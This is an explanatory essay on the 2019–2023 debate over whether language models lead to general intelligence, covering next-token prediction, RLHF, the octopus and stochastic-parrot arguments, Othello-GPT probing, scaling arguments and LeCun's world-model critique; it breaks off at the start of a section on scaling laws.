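# Are Conversational AI Systems a Dead End or a Route to Generally Useful Intelligence? The Arguments of 2019–2023 and How They Fared

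## What was in dispute, and what the systems were

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Claude Shannon described the first ones in 1948, and engineers later used them for spelling correction and speech recognition, as Hao (2025) recounts in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*. Between February 2019, when the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, and March 2023, when it released GPT-4, these programs grew large enough to write essays and computer code, translate, and answer questions on request. During those four years, the early GPT era, people argued about where the technology would lead.

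Some people saw the models as the beginnings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machine intelligence that would reason broadly, much as humans do, without separate training for each task. That definition follows Marcus and Davis (2020), who asked in *GPT-3, Bloviator* whether GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI. Its subtitle gives their answer, that the system "has no idea what it's talking about". A 2021 essay, *Neural Language Models*, names both possibilities in its subtitle, "A Path to Artificial General Intelligence or a Blind Alley?"

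Until late 2022, the argument was mostly about language models' ability to continue text rather than about chatbots. GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued whatever document a user began, and a dialogue was only one kind of document.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, sometimes divided in odd places. GPT-4's software cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's software keeps "940" whole but splits "941" into "9" and "41". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) attribute much of the models' trouble with arithmetic on long numbers to this inconsistency.

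They illustrate prediction with the unfinished sentence "The cat is on the". In the invented figures below, a model assigns probabilities to three candidates for the next token and spreads the remaining quarter or so over all the other tokens in its vocabulary.

| Candidate | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| roof | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| piano | 1/64 | 6 bits |

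The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token it equals $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the document goes on with "mat", the loss is 1 bit. If the cat turns out to be on the piano, the loss is 6 bits, because the model had allowed that only one chance in 64. Over a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is the average:

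$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Lower is better, and the figure that counts is the one for text outside the training data.

Training starts from random parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), so the first predictions are no better than chance. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true tokens more probable, and repeats this over billions of steps. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word is roughly as uncertain as picking among 8 equally likely words. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 99 to 8.6. That is a drop in loss from about 6.6 bits to 3.1. Humans get a perplexity of 1 to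 2.

To write, the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. This procedure isn't specific to any task, but a user can phrase many tasks so that doing them is the most likely way for the text to continue. Hao gives the example of a text that breaks off after "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:", which a good enough predictor will continue in Italian. But Hao also points out that the training text contains falsehoods, and that the most likely continuation of a question may be one of them.

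### What each stage of training adds

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model is trained to predict the next token in a large and mixed body of text. OpenAI pretrained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, which it found by following links that had earned at least three points on the discussion site Reddit. A model acquires most of its knowledge in this phase. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its later training. But Millière and Buckner stress that pretraining gives a model no preference for text that is true, useful or inoffensive.

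Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a particular kind. For instance, OpenAI proposed fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and then using it to generate reviews with a given star rating. The method works well, but someone usually has to collect thousands of examples or more for each task, and the model may learn features of those examples that are irrelevant to the task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), the OpenAI team that built GPT-3, cited both problems in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* as reasons to look for another method.

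Brown and colleagues proposed few-shot prompting, in which the user puts some solved examples into the input, typically 10 to 100, adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the pattern. The model's parameters do not change. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with only an instruction, 68.0 with one example and 71.2 with several. The last score beat every earlier model that also had to answer without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognizes one it had met in pretraining. They thought the answer probably varies by task, since a model may well learn a made-up word on the spot but must have learned to translate beforehand.

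GPT-3 still needed careful prompting to do what users asked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, instead produced similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation, since a web page containing one such request may well be a list of them. Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers responsible for the work, made this point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 treats the request as "text on a random webpage".

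Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is further training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
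2. The contractors ranked alternative answers from the models, on about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered some 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted its parameters toward answers that the reward model scored highly.

They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Raters who had supplied no training data chose InstructGPT about as often, which suggests that the contractors were not just rewarding their own taste.

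OpenAI said the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of pretraining. If OpenAI was right, a failure by GPT-3 in 2020 could mean either that the model lacked an ability or that nobody had yet found how to bring it out.

### The releases, 2019 to 2023

| Date | Release | Size or access |
|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion parameters; full model withheld at first |
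| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters |
| June 11, 2020 | GPT-3 programming interface | Private beta, on request |
| January 27, 2022 | InstructGPT | Becomes the default model on the interface |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT | Free "research preview" |
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | Size undisclosed; paying subscribers first |

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, then released larger versions in stages. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's samples on familiar subjects, such as Brexit, were reasonable. Its errors included descriptions of fires burning under water.

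GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI (2020) offered access through an application programming interface (API) rather than releasing the model itself. The API let customers' software send text to the model and get text back, and OpenAI chose who could use it. *Neural Language Models* objects that this prevented most researchers from investigating the largest systems.

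ChatGPT introduced little new technology. OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. OpenAI used InstructGPT's method and added conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, already had a comparable chatbot named Sparrow but had decided not to release it. The main change was that anyone could now ask a chatbot questions for free, and millions of people did so within weeks.

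GPT-4 accepted images as well as text. On a simulated bar exam it scored near the top tenth of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom tenth. Subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT could use it immediately. Developers had to join a waiting list, and the price was 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, according to *OpenAI Debuts GPT-4 Multi-Modal Generative AI Model With a Sense of Humor* (2023).

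OpenAI published GPT-4's weaknesses next to its scores, admitting that the model still hallucinated (made fluent statements that were false or had no basis in its sources) and could not learn from experience. But it cited competition and safety as reasons not to disclose the number of parameters, the computing power used, or how it had put together the training data. As a result, people arguing in 2023 about what size alone had achieved no longer knew how large the model was. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a retrospective survey, credits OpenAI with transparency for publishing the weaknesses, which is generous given how much the company withheld.

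### Three claims in one question

The debate over whether conversational AI was a "dead end" or a "route to intelligence" combined three claims that can be true or false independently. The text-only claim is that scaling up text prediction alone will produce human-level generality. The component claim is that language models will become the core of general systems once developers add other training and tools. The usefulness claim is that such systems will become dependable enough for a wide range of real work, whether or not they are considered intelligent.

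Critics tended to attack the text-only claim, which GPT-3's builders did not hold. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits", and gave three reasons. The training objective treats every token as equally important. Useful systems such as virtual assistants may need to take actions toward a goal, but a language model only predicts text. The models also lack grounding, the connection of words to the things, perceptions and actions they are about. Brown and colleagues suggested learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning, and adding images as remedies.

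OpenAI then did all of this with InstructGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, so GPT-4 is a poor test of the text-only claim. It still provides some evidence, because it got exactly the same score on the bar exam without image input, and human feedback made no difference to its average on multiple-choice questions. Its exam performance, at least, seems to have come mostly from text prediction.

The scaling hypothesis is the separate view that simple networks become generally intelligent when developers raise size, data and computing power far enough. It does not require the data to be text. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen found this view increasingly plausible and also accepted the component claim, writing of GPT's place in AGI in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), "Not the whole picture, but a big part." The blogger nostalgebraist had defended GPT-2 as a real advance in machine command of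 language, but was much less impressed by GPT-3's few-shot scores than its builders were. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who wrote *GPT-3, Bloviator* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, granted, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), that "GPT-3 is genuinely better than GPT-2", but denied that the underlying problem was any nearer a solution. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected the text-only claim but held that learning from unlabeled data, of which text prediction is one case, makes up the bulk of intelligence.

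People who built products argued mainly about usefulness. In BigDATAwire's *Experts Disagree on the Utility of Large Language Models* (2021), Vaibhav Nivargi, whose company Moveworks automates IT support, expected to put GPT-3's advances to use. Andrea Vattani of Spiketrap, a firm that tracks what people write about brands, thought the models were "hitting a wall". His software has to detect when "friends" means the television show, and he judged ready-made models too imprecise for that. Michelle Zhou, founder of the chatbot company Juji, expected large language models to help with chit-chat but fail at tasks that need fine-grained knowledge.

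All three nevertheless agreed that language models would achieve more in combination with other technologies. This is close to the component claim, but weaker. A model that supplies fluent wording to a system whose knowledge is stored in a database is a component of that system but hardly its core. Much of the apparent agreement about "building blocks" in these years leaves open whether people meant the core or merely a component. *Neural Language Models*, for example, rejects the text-only claim and calls a text-trained model a potentially very useful component, but leaves open how substantial a part of AGI such models would be.

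As of December 2026, systems descended from these models work as agents, in which a model repeatedly acts, receives the result and chooses the next step. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Developers built these systems by adding a great deal to text prediction, and their methods for making the systems behave as intended remain imperfect.

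## Arguments from principle: can predicting text produce understanding?

Optimists had an argument for the text-only claim that did not depend on test scores. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in October 2019 that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus (2020), in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, quotes the remark and calls it "fundamentally misguided". The clearest long version of the argument comes from someone who rejected it.

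### Four steps from lower loss to general intelligence

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, reconstructed the case that Gwern and others had been making:

1. Loss will keep falling. Developers can lower it with more data and computing power and no new ideas, so somebody will.
2. Loss may fall all the way to the true randomness of text, the noise that remains once a model has used every pattern, however hard.
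3. A model that good would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Ability grows fast enough along the way to matter.

The second step has a simple mathematical form. A model's average loss on a large body of text splits into two parts:

$$L = H + D$$

$H$ is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty left for a reader who had grasped every pattern in it. $D$ is the extra loss from what the model has not learned, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. More computing power does not change $H$, but the second step is the hope that it can reduce $D$ to zero. nostalgebraist thought this could well happen but saw little evidence either way, since the last patterns might be too hard for the models to learn.

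The third step follows from the range of subjects people write about. Web pages include textbooks on étale cohomology, an advanced branch of geometry, and transcripts of leading economists arguing. A model that cannot produce the next line of a proof, or the objection a particular economist would raise, scores slightly worse at prediction on every such page.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth, which carries the weight. The first three establish that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, and leave open how good is good enough. If a tenfold increase in computing power makes a model noticeably smarter, the argument is a forecast. If it takes a hundred tenfold increases, the argument has no practical importance, because nobody will ever build the computer. *The Scaling Hypothesis* raises the same worry: computer scientists already have algorithms that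 solve every problem in theory, given a computer bigger than the universe.

Gwern's account of how a model improves during training shows why the fourth step is hard to settle. The losses below are approximate and in bits per character.

| Loss | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; all characters are equally likely |
| 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
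| Under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | Human performance, on Gwern's estimate |

Most of the fall in prediction error comes from learning spelling and vocabulary, and little from anything people would call understanding. Take Gwern's sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned about gender gives "he" and "she" equal odds, which adds 1 bit of error. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning the rule reduces the error by about 0.014 bits per character here, and by much less over a whole library, where few sentences depend on it. Gwern concluded that "the last bits are deepest", because the abilities people value most account for only tiny remaining errors.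 But the same arithmetic supports one of the reasons for doubt that Gwern listed. A rule that reduces error so little also gives the training algorithm a very weak signal, and the model may learn more facts instead.

Gwern also had a reason to expect that models would find the rules. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition takes up, so memorizing works better early in training. But there are about eight billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, and a table of all their sums would be far larger than the procedure. With enough examples, the simplest way to predict the sums is to add the numbers. Gwern suggested that something similar had happened with more general skills, and that GPT-2 had been too small, or its training too short, to pick up new tasks from examples as GPT-3 did.

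That comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 was nearly all the evidence for the fourth step. Gwern asked what another 30 percent cut in loss would bring and answered, "I don't know."

nostalgebraist was not even sure about the comparison. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. Either the prompts had hidden most of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added little, and nostalgebraist said that no amount of prompting could show which.

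nostalgebraist also had an argument from the shape of the loss. In the invented example of the cat, the model gave "piano" a probability of 1/64 and "mat" 1/2. Adding 1/64 to the probability of "piano" saves a full bit whenever "piano" comes next. Adding the same 1/64 to "mat" saves only 0.04 bits. Training therefore works hardest on whatever the model does worst, which spreads improvement thinly over everything, and a bigger model should be slightly better at all tasks without suddenly mastering any. nostalgebraist expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", and no smarter in kind than GPT-2. By the time the essay came out in November 2021, its author had already added a correction: early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed sudden jumps on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

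"Banal" is a poor description of systems that now settle famous problems in mathematics. This shows the fourth step to be right only in a loose sense, because those systems are no longer pure text predictors.

### Prediction and interpretation

Marcus replied to Sutskever that comprehension is a matter of interpretation, and that prediction is only one component of it. People constantly understand words they did not predict. Shakespeare's audience was probably surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but understood him anyway. On this view, a reader interprets a sentence by working out who did what, where and why.

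GPT-2 was bad at this. When Marcus prompted it with a story about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave the total as five. When the story put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. It completed "I grew up in Rome" with a statement about speaking fluent Italian, but its completion for someone from Hamburg was that they spoke fluent English. It got about 20.6 percent right on a small benchmark that Marcus had presented in December 2019.

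The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand without predicting well. Sutskever had claimed the converse, that nobody could predict perfectly without understanding, and the example doesn't refute that. The cookie example supports his claim. A sensible text about one cookie on each of four plates will go on to give the total as four, so a model that predicts 24 has failed at prediction too. If interpretation consists of keeping track of the cookies, a perfect predictor has to do it.

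Marcus has a better case against real models, which are far from perfect. A network can cut its loss a lot by learning that a number comes next without learning which one. This is a reason to doubt the fourth step, and Marcus thought GPT-2's failures were evidence for that doubt. He treated the model as a test of the philosopher John Locke's view that knowledge comes from experience and hardly any of it is inborn. In his judgment, this view had every advantage with 40 gigabytes of text and had failed "so far". That qualification has mattered because later models counted the cookies without the inborn concepts of objects, space and time that he thought necessary.

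Marcus did not object to learning from text. He called it "absurd" to excuse GPT-2 on the grounds that it had not been trained on images, since readers understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes without a picture. Those readers have seen shoes, however, and other critics thought the problem was precisely that GPT-2 had learned from text alone.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. The linguist Emily Bender and her coauthor Alexander Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey:

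$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents. Understanding an expression $e$ means recovering the intent $i$ paired with it. For example, a listener who hears "Open the window!" has to connect the words to a request about an actual window. A language model's training data contains only the expressions, without the intents paired with them.

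Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar situations. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help her. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

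The story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus has not learned meaning, which is nearly true by definition, given how Bender and Koller define meaning. The second is a prediction about behavior, that the octopus's messages will eventually show that it hasn't. Only the second claim bears on whether such systems are useful. To support it, Bender and Koller say that people always have new things to talk about, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus memorizes, but as Gwern argued about addition, a learner with too much to memorize may find the rule instead.

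Their second thought experiment is easier to compare with real models. A language model is trained on all the Java code published on GitHub, without being shown what any program does when it runs, and is then asked for a program's output. Bender and Koller call the test ridiculous and unfair because the training data lacks what the model is being tested on, which they say is their point. But colleagues told them that published code includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a program should return for a given input. If a function doubles numbers and a check begins by calling it on 7, the next token is 14, and the general way to predict such tokens is to work out what programs do. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests supply some grounding, but say that human developers would have to equip the learner to recognize them. That seems wrong for a next-token predictor, which is penalized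 in training for missing the 14 whether or not anyone has told it what a unit test is.

Web text is full of similar pairings of code with output, questions with answers, and recipes with complaints about the result, so real language models were never trained on quite the pure form that the argument requires. But no amount of text lets the octopus pick a coconut out of a pile of objects.

Bender and Koller drew a narrower conclusion than many who cite their octopus argument. They thought large language models might well become important components of a system that understands language, and they said the argument does not cover models trained on more than form, for example on photographs paired with text. Human feedback is also at least a weak signal of intent. By 2023 developers had added both feedback and images to the leading systems, so the strict version of the argument no longer applied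 to them.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They called a language model "a stochastic parrot", "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. Much of the paper concerns social harms, but it also explains why the output seems meaningful. People understand each other by building a picture of what the other person believes and intends. They do this automatically, even when they have never met the writer, so they do it with machine text too. On this account, readers supply the coherence themselves. Bender, Gebru and colleagues worried that researchers were wasting effort on a technology that could "cheat its way through tests" of understanding.

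"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that a model's text has no basis in communicative intent, in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Its reason for all three claims is that the training data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reasonable ground for denying intent, but it doesn't show that the network contains no model of the world. Researchers can check for one by examining the network's internal workings.

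### Looking inside for a world

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a string of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. They trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next token in 20 million randomly generated legal games, without giving it the board or the rules.

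The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on the full test data was 0.02 percent.

They then looked for the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. They used probes, which are small separate classifiers that take the activations and output, in this case, whether a given square is black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the time on a network with random parameters, which suggests that the best probe wasn't simply working out the board for itself from the list of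 moves.

A network might still encode the board without using that information to predict moves. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations mid-game until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed color, then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted to the moves legal on the altered board.

The network's representation of the board at first seemed nonlinear, because linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network records squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever is about to move, rather than as black or white. In those terms the representation is linear, and adding or subtracting a vector is enough to change the board state the network uses.

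Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that training on form alone can never give a network a model of the world that produced the data. But Othello is an easier case than web text. The moves completely determine the board and every training game is legal, whereas the web contains mistakes, lies and fiction about a world that no text fully determines. The result also doesn't answer Bender and Koller's narrower point about reference, because nothing connects the network's board to a physical one.

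Later work also found that such a model may be patchier than the probes suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network carries over to new tasks by retraining it many times on tiny made-up datasets and checking its predictions for cases the data left out. If the network relies on a model of the Othello board, for instance, it should treat two games alike when they lead to the same position and differently when they do not. Instead, its predictions tended to depend on the set of legal next moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them.

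Their main example comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their paths, and Isaac Newton later found the force that explains the ellipses and much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network that GPT models use, on simulated orbits. It predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets to see whether it had learned more than Kepler's description. It had not. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best summarized them made no physical sense and differed between sets of solar systems.

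Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Its designers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so neighboring positions began training as unrelated as "cat" and "Tuesday". The network never fully recovered the map. Liu and colleagues fed in plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not snowball. With a long stretch of the orbit to look back on, the network now fitted an ellipse, like Kepler. When they let it see only the most recent positions, it computed forces, like Newton. Newton's law needs no more than that, because over a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position follows from the last two:

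$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\,\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)-GM\,\frac{\vec r(t)}{|\vec r(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\vec r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $GM$ measures the sun's pull. Prediction can therefore produce the deeper law if the shortcut is unavailable. But Liu and colleagues knew which shortcut to block because they already knew Newton's answer. Someone looking for an undiscovered law would have to guess, although "the near past matters most" is a fairly natural guess in physics.

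### Can a network find a rule that reaches beyond its data?

Before GPT-4, the LessWrong post *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* had made a general objection of this kind, arguing that neural networks work mainly by interpolation, filling in between the examples they have seen. Its main example is a network made of straight-line pieces that learns the curve $y = x^2$ from examples between 0 and 3. Within that range, the network can be as accurate as anyone likes. Beyond 3, however many examples it has seen within the range, it continues in a straight line with a slope of about 6, so at $x = 10$ it gives roughly 51 instead of 100.

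Scientific discovery requires rules that hold outside the range of the data. Galileo noticed that the period of a pendulum depends on its length and not on the weight at the end, a rule that applies to any pendulum. The post expresses doubt that a GPT model could read about pendulums, find such a rule and apply it consistently. GPT-3's physics results gave some support to this doubt. It scored 35 percent on multiple-choice questions at about high-school level, where guessing would score 25 percent.

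The post describes an exception called grokking. Researchers had found that small transformers, after long enough training on certain arithmetic operations, sometimes jump to perfect accuracy, apparently because they have found the exact rule. The post predicted that this would be rare. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image-processing network on more than a million examples of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. The network was just large enough to express the rules, but it could not learn to predict even two steps ahead. The post also cites the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that very different functions can fit the same data equally well, so there is no particular reason to expect training to find the true one.

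The parabola example applies less well to language models than it seems to. A network that maps numbers to numbers can only fit a curve to the points. A language model can also write "$y = x^2$" and use it to work out the value at 10, because formulas and their use are patterns in text. This doesn't settle the harder question of whether a model can find a formula nobody has written down.

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematics that nobody had written down. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim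 about when one set of polynomials can undo another, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof, since checked by computer, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part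 of the creative step, which makes this the least useful of the three results for judging what a network can find by itself.

The other two are hard to describe as interpolation between examples. Nobody had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so no textbook contained one. A defender of the interpolation argument could reply that the models were interpolating among mathematical techniques, much as the post describes GPT-2's imitation of Allen Ginsberg as interpolation among Ginsberg-like sentences. But mathematicians also work by recombining known techniques, so interpolation in that sense is no longer much of a limitation.

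None of these results came from a plain text predictor, so they support the component claim but offer little support for the text-only claim. The post had acknowledged that a GPT model could be a component of a dangerously capable AI. Mathematics also has an advantage over physics because a system can check a proof without doing an experiment. If a model proposes a new law of pendulums, someone has to test it on a real pendulum.

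### LeCun's sum, and the physical world

Yann LeCun's objection is that text leaves out most of what there is to know about the physical world. He supports it by comparing the data in a language model's training text with the data a young child receives through sight, a calculation he was still presenting in late 2026. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence", 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, at about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second.

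$$\text{Text: } 30\times10^{12}\times 3 \text{ bytes} = 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

$$\text{Sight: } 16{,}000\times 3{,}600 \text{ s}\times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

A person would need thousands of years to read that much text, yet a small child takes in as much data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gets. By this measure, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, or some 24,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Nearly all of it repeats what came a moment before. Text is much less repetitive, because somebody thought each sentence worth writing. People blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else without any of those 115 terabytes, although they do have touch,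 hearing and a body to move around in. The two totals are also about equal, so if bytes were what mattered, language models would already have had about as much experience as a four-year-old.

LeCun's own theory is a further reason to distrust the measure. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he argues that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and that an intelligent system has to discard it. By that argument, the system would discard most of the bytes in the optic nerve. The calculation does point to a real gap in text, since people seldom write down what everybody can see, but the size of that gap in terabytes doesn't measure how much a machine loses by it.

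The conversation contains a better argument. A model can predict text by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Developers have tried cutting video into squares and treating the squares like words, but LeCun says this "doesn't work that well". Scientists get around such problems by choosing what to ignore. For example, the gas law $PV = nRT$ predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without the position and speed of every molecule.

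LeCun wants machines to learn such simplifications for themselves. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network turns an observation into an abstract summary and another predicts the next summary, without reproducing every detail of the scene. This design can fail through what LeCun calls "collapse", in which the first network gives the same summary for everything, making prediction trivially easy and useless.

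The goal is a world model, which for LeCun is more specific than the board inside Othello-GPT. It takes the state of the world and an action under consideration, and predicts the state that would result:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A machine with a good $f$ can simulate actions and search for a sequence that reaches its goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search. Some newer systems do a primitive version, in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. He grants that such a system can check its own answers when they are programs or mathematical proofs. This helps explain why AI has done so well in programming and mathematics, and it means the mathematical results of 2026 contradict him less than they might seem to.

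LeCun left Meta to build such models at a new company, AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so he now has a commercial interest in the failure of the rival approach. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he said that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", and that almost none of the systems sold as agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*).

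LeCun's claim is hard to reconcile with the day-long programming tasks that software agents finish, but those agents can run a command, read the error message and try again. A robot carrying a glass of water gets only one attempt. His claim is most plausible for robots, which need to foresee consequences and plan movements in unfamiliar surroundings. He says that today's AI does not come close to animals at either, though this is an expert's judgment and not a measurement. His claim also covers AI in general, including robots that learn from cameras, so if he is right, the problem is not limited to training on text. He expects progress to be slow. He told the audience at Brown that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they are on a good path to human intelligence.

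## How measured improvement with scale was read

Whether text prediction could lead to general intelligence within anyone's budget depended on how much a model improves with each tenfold increase in computing power. OpenAI researchers partly measured this in January 2020. Over the next two years, people made opposite forecasts from the same curves and test scores.

### What the scaling laws measured

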